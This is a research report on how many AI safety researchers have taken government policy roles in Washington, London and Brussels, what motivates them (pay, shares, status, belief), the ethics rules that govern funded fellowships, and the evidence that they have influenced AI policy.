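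| | An organised network has captured policy (Sacks, Trump officials) | Governments need the expertise, and good rules cost little (Horizon, Bradford, Abiri) | The movement serves AI companies or crowds out present harms (*Politico*'s critics, Greenwood, Williams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | Many people across Congress, agencies and think tanks, most of them paid by the same few donors | Few people compared with the need, and technical posts still hard to fill | A modest total, concentrated in the offices that write AI law, with few specialists in present harms beside them |
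| **Motives** | Ideology, together with Anthropic's commercial advantage | Public service and concern about the risks, whoever pays the salary | Often sincere belief, but shaped by donors, peers and ties to the leading labs |
| **Influence** | Stricter rules than elected politicians would otherwise have chosen | Better-drafted rules, with politicians still deciding what they should achieve | Attention to distant risks, weaker rules on products already in use, and licensing that suits large firms |
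| **Economic cost** | High: later releases, fewer start-ups and ground lost to China | Low, or even a gain, where rules are clear and predictable; high where they are badly designed | Uneven: small competitors pay, large companies benefit, and the public goes on bearing the present harms |

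## How many safety researchers have moved into policy roles

Counts of safety researchers who have moved into policy roles in Washington range from one to about 150, depending on who is included. Paul Christiano, a well-known technical safety researcher, took a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and two other cases arguably count too. Including everyone whose policy job or fellowship received money from funders worried about AI brings the total to about 150, though many of these people have never done safety research. In London and Brussels, by contrast, governments have employed safety staff directly.

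### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service supplies most of the people in the larger count. A job advertisement from January 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), says that more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, mainly in AI and biotechnology policy. Horizon was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far, which brings the total to about 115. (Elsewhere the same advertisement gives the figure as "100+", presumably because it includes some of the new cohort.)

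Horizon also credits its events, career advice and headhunting with "many dozens" of job moves, and more than 60 people have been through a part-time training programme it started in 2025. These numbers come from an organisation trying to attract staff and donors, and some people probably appear in more than one of them. The placements are the easiest to check, since each fellow has a named host.

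A running total overstates how many fellows are serving at any one time. Junior fellows serve for six months and full fellows for twelve, with the possibility of a second term, according to an advertisement on the job site Rise. So Washington probably had about 35 to 50 serving fellows in 2026. Former fellows add to the network because "a large majority" of them stay in policy, according to Horizon's 2026 advertisement. Founders Pledge reported that all of them did. If that continues, the number of former fellows in policy jobs will grow every year even if the cohorts don't.

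The most useful source on where the fellows worked is a critical Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House, or to think tanks as different as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that does much of its work for the government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also lists the Brookings Institution among the think tanks.

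The fifteen fellows whom the Examiner calls "a small army" were spread over several years. That is a small number for a legislature with 535 voting members, and less than a fifth of the fellows Horizon had placed by January 2026. The larger number in Republican offices also fits badly with the idea of a Democratic operation, although Horizon had a practical reason to favour those offices once Republicans controlled both chambers.

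Congress employs few AI specialists, so fifteen is a larger number than it may seem. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In other offices, an aide handles AI along with several other subjects and relies on briefings from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. A fellow who works full time on AI may therefore be the only person in the office who does.

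The sixteenth cohort of TechCongress, an older fellowship that places technologists in Congress, has 15 members, who advise on AI, privacy, energy and cybersecurity (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Horizon's 2026 cohort is more than twice as large, but its fellows are spread across agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, or roughly 30 for every fellow Horizon has ever placed. That count includes people who lobbied on AI among many other issues, so the ratio of full-time AI advocates to Horizon fellows is lower.

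### How large the safety field is

The usual estimate of the field's size comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated how many full-time workers each had, and arrived at a total of about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent figure for 2022 was 400.

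The lists include several government bodies, which makes it possible to work out how much of the field governments employed in 2025:

| Government body | Estimated full-time safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical | 50 |
| UK AISI, governance | 25 |
| European AI Office | 50 |
| CAISI (United States) | 10 |
| **Total** | **135** |

These bodies account for about 12% of the 1,100. The American centre accounts for less than 1%, although the loudest complaints about safety researchers in government are about Washington. Horizon is on neither list, so the estimate leaves out most of its fellows.

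These figures are rough because the author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that the estimate of ten for his organisation should be nearer 18. He added that the method misses academics who work on safety without using the label. A commenter from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the post's figure of 25 people for his centre was too high, since only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI.

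The author also included the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the present harms of AI. The 135 government workers are a similarly mixed group. The estimate counts people who had safety jobs in government, without separating out those who had been safety researchers before they were hired.

### The American testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government's main employer of safety researchers began as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five people to its leadership, of whom only Paul Christiano had made a career in technical AI safety.

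Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also started a programme to test AI companies' models. As the institute's head of AI safety, he was to design and run tests of frontier models, chiefly for capabilities that threaten national security.

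A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and one source alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many people had made the threat. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not responded before publication.

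The article also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who said Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that Biden's executive order had given the institute. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They were used to carefully measuring things that exist, and the new institute had to measure hypothetical risks without settled methods. A scientist could worry about that without having any opinion on effective altruism. The article is therefore fair evidence that some employees objected to Christiano, but weak evidence of a general revolt. Raimondo appointed him despite the objections.

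The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and emphasis. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Carvao, 2025). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao found the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also said the centre would make sure AI met national security standards.

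The centre continued testing models under its new name. In *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Johnson describes its informal work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to find out whether their models could hack computer systems or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. It also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

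In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. His research dealt with supervising models more capable than the people checking them. One of his studies at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could train a stronger one.

Burns left the job after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not give it unrestricted use of its models.

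The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still onboarding when it picked someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Both accounts can be true, since the department gave no reason for changing its mind. If Burns never finished onboarding, he arguably never held the post, which affects whether he belongs in the count.

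Since then, nobody from AI safety research has led the centre. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), took over in the meantime. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

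The centre also stopped publishing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order on frontier models, which required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

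Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, protested in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd argued for publication on the grounds of competition with China, which Sacks also cites when arguing against safety rules.

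By autumn, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Information*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

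In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre could use more money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the United Kingdom spends on its equivalent, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The American figure has barely changed since March 2024, when Senator Schumer announced up to $10 million to set up the original institute. Representative Obernolte wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by law, which would at least make it harder for a president to close.

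### London and Brussels

The British institute hired senior safety researchers early and put them in charge of its technical work. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined in 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. He co-invented debate as a method of supervising AI models. Jade Leung, who studied AI governance at Oxford and then worked on it at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI.

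Some people with influence over British AI policy came from outside the field. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, and Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister before Leung, were both technology investors. Hogarth had publicly called for slower development of very powerful AI, so he would belong in a count based on people's beliefs but not in one based on research.

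In Brussels, the European AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Many of its staff are lawyers and career civil servants, so the estimate of 50 safety workers there probably counts everyone assigned to the subject, whatever their background. Outside researchers played a more visible role in drafting the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with those rules. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four drafting groups.

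Several of the 13 came from AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, chaired the group on reducing the most serious risks. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British science secretary and helped set up UK AISI. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally. But Marietje Schaake, who chaired that group, was a former member of the European Parliament, and other groups had chairs from computer science and copyright law. The appointments ended when the Commission published the finished code in July 2025.

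### A strict count and a broad one

Under a strict definition, someone counts only if they published research on AI safety or existential risk and then took a public post. The best-known cases are these:

| Person | Earlier research | Public post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Paper on reducing the risk of human extinction (2007) | Technology and security posts in the White House, 2021–22 | Left to run RAND |
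| Paul Christiano | Training from human feedback; model testing | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 | Administration renamed and redirected the institute, June 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | AI debate as a method of supervision | Research director, then chief scientist, UK AISI, from 2024 | Still there in 2025 |
| Jade Leung | AI governance | Chief technology officer, UK AISI; prime minister's adviser from 2025 | Kept a government role when she became adviser |
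| Yoshua Bengio | Risks of advanced AI | Chair of an EU drafting group, 2024–25 | Code published, July 2025 |
| Markus Anderljung | Regulation of frontier models | Vice-chair of an EU drafting group, 2024–25 | Code published, July 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Supervising models stronger than their supervisors | Chosen as director of CAISI, April 2026 | Removed after four days |

Three of the seven cases are American, and two of those are doubtful. Matheny's paper was about extinction in general, and he had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm before he founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so it would be odd to call him a safety researcher who moved into government. Burns may never have formally started. A strict count could exclude both, leaving Christiano as the only American case.

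The table covers people whose appointments attracted attention, so the strict count leaves out less prominent employees. Including them would raise the American total to at most 13, even if all of CAISI's estimated ten safety staff in 2025 had published safety research beforehand. The same assumption about UK AISI's 50 technical workers would put the British total above 50.

The broad definition takes in anyone in a policy role whom a safety-minded funder pays, directly or through another organisation. For Washington, the count grows as the link to the funder gets weaker:

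| Group | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows placed or in training, 2022–26 | 115 | 115 |
| Safety staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025 estimate | 20 | 135 |
| TechCongress fellows, 2026 | 15 | 150 |

TechCongress is on the list because Horizon gave $240,000 to the foundation behind it, according to the grants database Impala. A critic could say that Horizon's donors helped pay for TechCongress's fellows, but a fellow who works on energy policy would not normally be counted as an AI safety person. Horizon also gave $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs a large, long-established fellowship for scientists in government. Counting those fellows would add hundreds of people, most of whom have nothing to do with AI.

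Its largest recorded grant, $544,000, went to the Federation of American Scientists, where Kaushik worked when he defended Christiano's appointment. The broad definition of safety people, if applied loosely enough, would also include Kaushik.

So the broad count for Washington is at least ten times the strict one, and 150 times if only Christiano qualifies. But the broad definition also drops people from the strict list. It leaves out Irving and nearly everyone else at UK AISI, because British taxpayers pay them. Washington looks like the centre of the movement if we count people by funder, but London does if we count working researchers.

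Sacks's claim that a network has captured policy depends on the broad number and on the people in it wanting roughly the same things. The Daily Caller News Foundation assumes they do when it says that fellows paid by Open Philanthropy are working to shift policy towards existential risk. The fellows' backgrounds and hosts make that a poor assumption. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* profiles a fellow with a master's degree in biological threats and infectious disease who went to a security think tank and then to the executive branch. O'Neil would count towards the 115, though nothing in his training concerns AI.

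Fellows who do work on AI disagree with each other as well. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that these fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and that some are sceptical of it. The source was friendly to the institute, but the article also mentions that some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or warning against burdensome regulation, which is easier to verify. Horizon says that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that host offices decide what fellows work on.

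Horizon's programme probably attracts more people who worry about catastrophe than an ordinary congressional internship does, given its history and the jobs it advertises in AI and biotechnology policy. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, two of its leaders came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board. Horizon says its many donors span the ideological spectrum, but their gifts are very unequal. The grants database Grantable lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $75,000 in 2024 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

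Any estimate of how many more there are is a guess. If between a quarter and three-quarters of the 115 fellows take existential risk seriously, Horizon has brought between about 29 and 86 such people into policy jobs. The grant records are consistent with both ends of that range. An anonymous survey of current and former fellows would narrow it, and Horizon could run one cheaply because it already surveys its fellows about the programme.

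## What draws safety researchers into government, and what drives them out

A safety researcher who could work at a leading AI company usually takes a large pay cut to work in government. Defenders see this as a sign of sincerity, while critics suspect other motives because of who funds the jobs and what careers they lead to. A researcher may think the work matters, need a funder to be able to afford the move, or expect the job to help a later career. Some researchers also own shares in companies that the government may regulate. One person can have all of these motives, but they don't always predict the same behaviour.

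### Belief in the work

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's best-known publisher of career advice, asks readers to compare careers by how much good they would do, and it has long recommended AI policy. The reasoning is that few people in government understand advanced AI, while a government's rules can bind every developer. One more well-informed official might therefore prevent more harm than one more researcher at a single company, even if the official has only a small chance of changing any given rule.

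In a post, ethanelasky tells AI safety workers that they can study the pending bills and brief a congressional staffer in several hours, and calls this "an excellent return on your time" for anyone good at talking to people. For those who want to do more, ethanelasky suggests a job as a staffer or a Horizon fellowship.

The advice also recommends jobs as preparation for other jobs. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on effective altruism's opportunities board, recommends the programme for "building career capital" and for testing whether policy work suits the applicant. Career capital means the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more effective later. Both committed altruists and people who simply want a better job may therefore take a fellowship expecting to achieve little during it.

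Belief often isn't enough to get people into government. Founders Pledge says that less than 1% of new AI PhDs go there, and blames low pay and a slow, confusing hiring process. The Horizon fellows it interviewed all felt that the organization had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. They had reason to speak well of Horizon, and Founders Pledge was recommending it to donors, but their answer is plausible. If it is true, funders' money has brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

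### How a nonprofit can pay someone who works in government

Federal agencies usually take on outside researchers on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing by Assignment* that Congress meant the Act mainly to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal experts. Within about five years, federal agencies were using it to bring in outsiders. By 2022, people on these assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation.

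Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the agency must first certify that the nonprofit is eligible. A nonprofit is eligible if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency, the nonprofit and the employee must then sign a written agreement. An assignment can last two years and be extended for up to two more.

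The employee must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position at the organisation that sends them. A professor on loan can meet this condition more easily than a Horizon fellow, whose full-time salary starts with the placement, so agencies may bring in some fellows under other hiring powers.

Most people on IPA assignments remain employees of the organisation that sent them. The agency can reimburse that organisation for all, some or none of their pay. Federal law normally forbids officials from taking an outside salary for their government work, but Cui and colleagues report that the government's ethics office treats IPA cost-sharing as lawful because the Act provides for it.

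One organisation can pay a government worker's salary while another bears the cost. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan, of its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, while he worked in the Biden White House. The government repaid Georgetown every month, so taxpayers covered his salary, although Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of the centre's funding at the time. When an agency doesn't reimburse the nonprofit, the nonprofit's donors bear the cost.

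The IPA statute, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lists executive agencies, courts and several legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't name the offices of members or committees of Congress, though news reports often say that the IPA covers Congress too. The statute does allow the government's personnel office to add "similar agencies".

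Each chamber's ethics rules provide a separate basis for congressional fellowships. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the House bans private subsidies for official work, including free labour, but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. An outside employer may then pay the fellow's usual salary, but the fellow may not carry a House business card.

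### Horizon's donors and the conflict-of-interest objection

Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave it $2.9 million in seed money. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the funder openly described the original programme as a way for people interested in its "priority areas" to gain experience of US policy work and test their fit for it. Those areas included the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology.

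Grantable found $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of that, $11.8 million, in 2023. Another 58% came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund hands over money and later recommends where it should go. The filings name the organisation but not the donor, so for more than half of the money, no one can use public records to check Horizon's claim that its donors are ideologically varied.

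The best-known objection to Horizon comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Its director of congressional oversight, Tim Stretton, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write new laws about its own field, and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had earlier told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes.

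Stretton's description is partly wrong. Horizon accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of grants and nonprofits. But some fellows have come straight from AI companies, and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic gives Horizon's largest known donor a financial interest in AI law. Horizon's reply deals with donors who give orders. Donors don't need to do that if the programme attracts people who already share their priorities, and the original fellowship set out to find such people.

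The ethics rules don't fit this situation well. The Senate forbids fellows to work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and the House forbids duties that benefit the sponsor even indirectly. In one House manual example, a drug company pays a scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company. Horizon has no product to sell, but if its donors want strict AI rules because they fear a catastrophe, a fellow who helps write those rules has advanced their cause without making anyone richer.

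A closer comparison comes from POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, which investigated fellowships unrelated to AI safety. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, sponsored Robert Bartolo's fellowship in Senator Bob Casey's office in 2014 and 2015. Bartolo worked there on legislation to promote charging stations along highways while IEEE-USA was publicly recommending the same thing. POGO thought this seemed to break the Senate's rule against even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Casey's office said it barred outside fellows from working on any issue that could conflict with their sponsor.

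POGO also checked all 2,014 Senate fellowship forms on file in April 2016. About 27% didn't name the source of the fellow's pay, and about 24% left out the amount. The House kept no such records, and POGO called for them in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows*. Disclosure would at least let outsiders count the fellows each donor supports.

### Two years' pay

For 2027, Horizon offers fellows $130,000 a year and senior fellows $190,000 or more, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows, who are eligible only for think tank placements, get $78,000. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised a safety research job at $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

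| Horizon level | Salary per year | Over two years | Gap from the Anthropic salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $78,000 | $156,000 | $544,000 to $844,000 |
| Fellow | $130,000 | $260,000 | $440,000 to $740,000 |
| Senior fellow | $190,000 or more | $380,000 or more | At most $320,000 to $620,000 |

The table assumes a second term at the same salary and leaves out benefits. The junior figure is only for scale, because junior terms last six months and few people at that level could get the Anthropic job.

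Company shares make the gap much larger. Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost it that amount in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker per month. About $1.1 billion of this was share awards, spread over about 5,300 employees, according to a Chinese summary of the company's filing, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). At that rate, the average employee receives about $1.7 million in shares over two years. A researcher who got the average award on top of the advertised salary would make nine or ten times as much as a Horizon fellow. New hires may get much less than the average, though, and the quarter before a stock market listing may not be typical.

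Someone who turns down such an offer for a fellowship isn't trying to maximise their pay over the next two years, but only some of the fellows face that choice. Horizon also recruits historians, lawyers and doctors, who were never going to take a research job at Anthropic and for whom $130,000 may be a raise. A former lab employee who is already rich from shares can give up a salary without much hardship.

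Horizon also limits its pay because, as Zwetsloot said in 2023, paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later work for a government salary. The base salary for most fellows was $105,000 then and has since risen by about 24%.

Even for people who did have a company offer, a pay cut is weaker evidence of sincerity if policy work leads to higher pay later. Suppose a researcher gives up $440,000 over two years, and her policy experience then gets her a job that pays $100,000 a year more than she would otherwise have earned. She would recover the loss in about four and a half years in that job, so a patient careerist could make the same choice as a sincere altruist.

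### Status and the way back to industry

Government work also offers access and status. Peter Winokur, an engineer, spent almost four years in Senator Harry Reid's office on a salary from IEEE-USA. He noticed that "people have a tendency to return phone calls from a Senate office". POGO quotes him on his calls to a state attorney general and a utility executive. A young researcher at an AI company would rarely get that kind of attention from politicians.

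If status were the main attraction, fellows would choose famous offices over obscure ones where they could do more. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so knowing which ones they decline would help test this, but Horizon doesn't publish that information. Horizon does advertise that over 90% of its alumni work full-time in "policy and government" roles, but this is little help because those roles could include jobs on a company's policy team.

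Some people move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Neither was a technical safety researcher. The usual worry is that officials will go easy on a future employer. Anthropic supports some regulation, so an official who hoped to work there might instead favour the rules it wants.

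Asked about traffic in the other direction, Zwetsloot said that some fellows from AI companies had become quite critical of their former employers.

The companies also offer technical staff the newest models and the computers to run experiments on them. A researcher who believes safety depends on what happens inside the labs could leave government for the same reason others enter it, though the move would look the same as leaving for the money.

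### Shares in companies that new rules would govern

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day but has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and the listing has made many of them very rich.

At the listing price, Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average doesn't subtract what holders must pay to exercise their options, and a few large holdings raise it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, expected at least 400 early hires to be worth $100 million or more each.

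A researcher's shares in an AI company can affect her finances more than her salary does. Suppose a former employee with $40 million in Anthropic stock takes a $130,000 policy job. A rule that changes the share price by 1% makes her $400,000 richer or poorer, about three years' pay. She might not let this affect her work, but others would reasonably want to know about the shares.

Federal law covers part of the problem. Cui and colleagues explain that an official, including someone on an IPA assignment, may not take part in a matter in which they or their home employer has a financial interest. The ban applies to decisions about particular companies or a small, identifiable class of them, but not to broad policy. It would probably cover a rule for the handful of companies that train frontier models, but not a general rule on AI in hiring. The ban doesn't extend to the interests of an employer's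 donors, so a Horizon fellow without shares has no legal conflict merely because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

Donations will spread this interest to groups whose staff own no shares. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects AI company listings to bring the effective altruism movement a huge new source of money. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to so much wealth going to people who are effective altruists or close to it.

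So far, this money hasn't kept the field loyal to Anthropic. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. The protesters may have less to lose than the shareholders who didn't attend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe "Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

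Some people in Washington want firmer separation between the labs and those who check them. ethanelasky reports hearing of draft conditions that would bar government-licensed evaluators from hiring anyone who had recently left a frontier lab, even people with no shares. Some versions would also license only for-profit organisations. ethanelasky argues that such conditions could exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known groups that test models for dangerous behaviour, and leave the work to less capable evaluators.

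A cooling-off period would make it harder for a lab to influence its own evaluation through recent employees. It would also exclude some of the people who know most about the models, and former employees could still own shares in the lab after it ended. Requiring evaluators' staff to sell their shares, or to stay out of work on a former employer, would address the financial conflict more directly.

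### Political exposure

Researchers who join government also risk opposition over their former employers or other ties, a risk they mostly don't face in a laboratory job. Collin Burns and Paul Christiano both had the research experience that the government said it needed. Burns lost his post as head of the American testing centre within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, and Christiano's appointment drew threats of resignation over his ties to effective altruism.

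Less prominent staff are exposed too. In early 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley began what he called a "sweeping review" of IPA assignments, after *Politico* reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Under the regulations, an agency can end an IPA assignment at any time and should give 30 days' notice where possible. An assignment also ends automatically if the person loses their job at the organisation that sent them, so pressure on a nonprofit or its donors can lead to its staff losing their government posts.

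These risks should push people with lab or effective altruist ties towards think tanks, state governments or London, and leave federal agencies with candidates who have less experience of frontier models. It is too early to tell whether this year's attacks have had that effect on applicants to Horizon, who choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. The deadline for the 2027 fellowship was 30 August 2026, just before the administration began its campaign against the movement.

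Someone who takes a federal post knowing all this probably cares about the work, or is very ambitious.

### Which motives the evidence can separate

The pay figures can distinguish a wish for money now from other motives, at least among people who had a company offer, but not belief from ambition, because either could lead someone to accept a badly paid year in the Senate. A former fellow's later choice between an obscure but useful public job and a prestigious or lucrative one elsewhere can help distinguish those two, but observers would still have to know where the person believed they could do the most good.

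Some Horizon fellows have argued in print against heavy AI regulation, which suggests that donors don't dictate what fellows say. But donors may still shape the group as a whole by paying for a programme that attracts certain people. If Horizon collected applicants' views, comparing those of successful and rejected applicants would help test this.

Financial interest and belief are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. Many of the lab employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July presumably held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than taking a pay cut. The evidence is still imperfect, because a slowdown that bound every company might also protect the leaders.

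## Whether their presence has changed policy

Safety researchers and their allies have shaped the text of several policies, and without them California would probably have no law on frontier models. They have achieved much less in Washington. President Trump revoked the executive order they had helped write, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

Someone can hold a post for years without changing anything, so a list of appointments is not evidence of influence. Better evidence would have three parts: a text that follows something the person proposed earlier, a record of their part in drafting it, and a reason to think the outcome would have differed without them. The last is the hardest to find because most policies have several groups of supporters, any one of which might have been enough to get the policy adopted.

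The test will miss some influence. Meyer and three co-authors (2025) studied two bodies that bring researchers and officials together, including the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and concluded that getting research into policy depends on building relationships, not only on simplifying the findings. A conversation between colleagues can change a bill and leave no record, so influence in a case that fails the test is unproven but still possible.

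### RAND and Biden's executive order

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny (2023), *Artificial Intelligence*). In September his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also come from Biden's White House, presented six more detailed proposals to another subcommittee (Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, used the act to require the kinds of reports Matheny had described.

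A year later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. A comparison of the two texts shows that this is an exaggeration:

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports on the largest clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
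| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Made developers above the same threshold report what protection they had |
| Have independent assessors review frontier models, with unsafe ones held back | Made developers report the results of their own safety tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
| Check the identity of customers who order synthetic DNA, and screen the sequences they order | Called for a screening framework, and told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow it |

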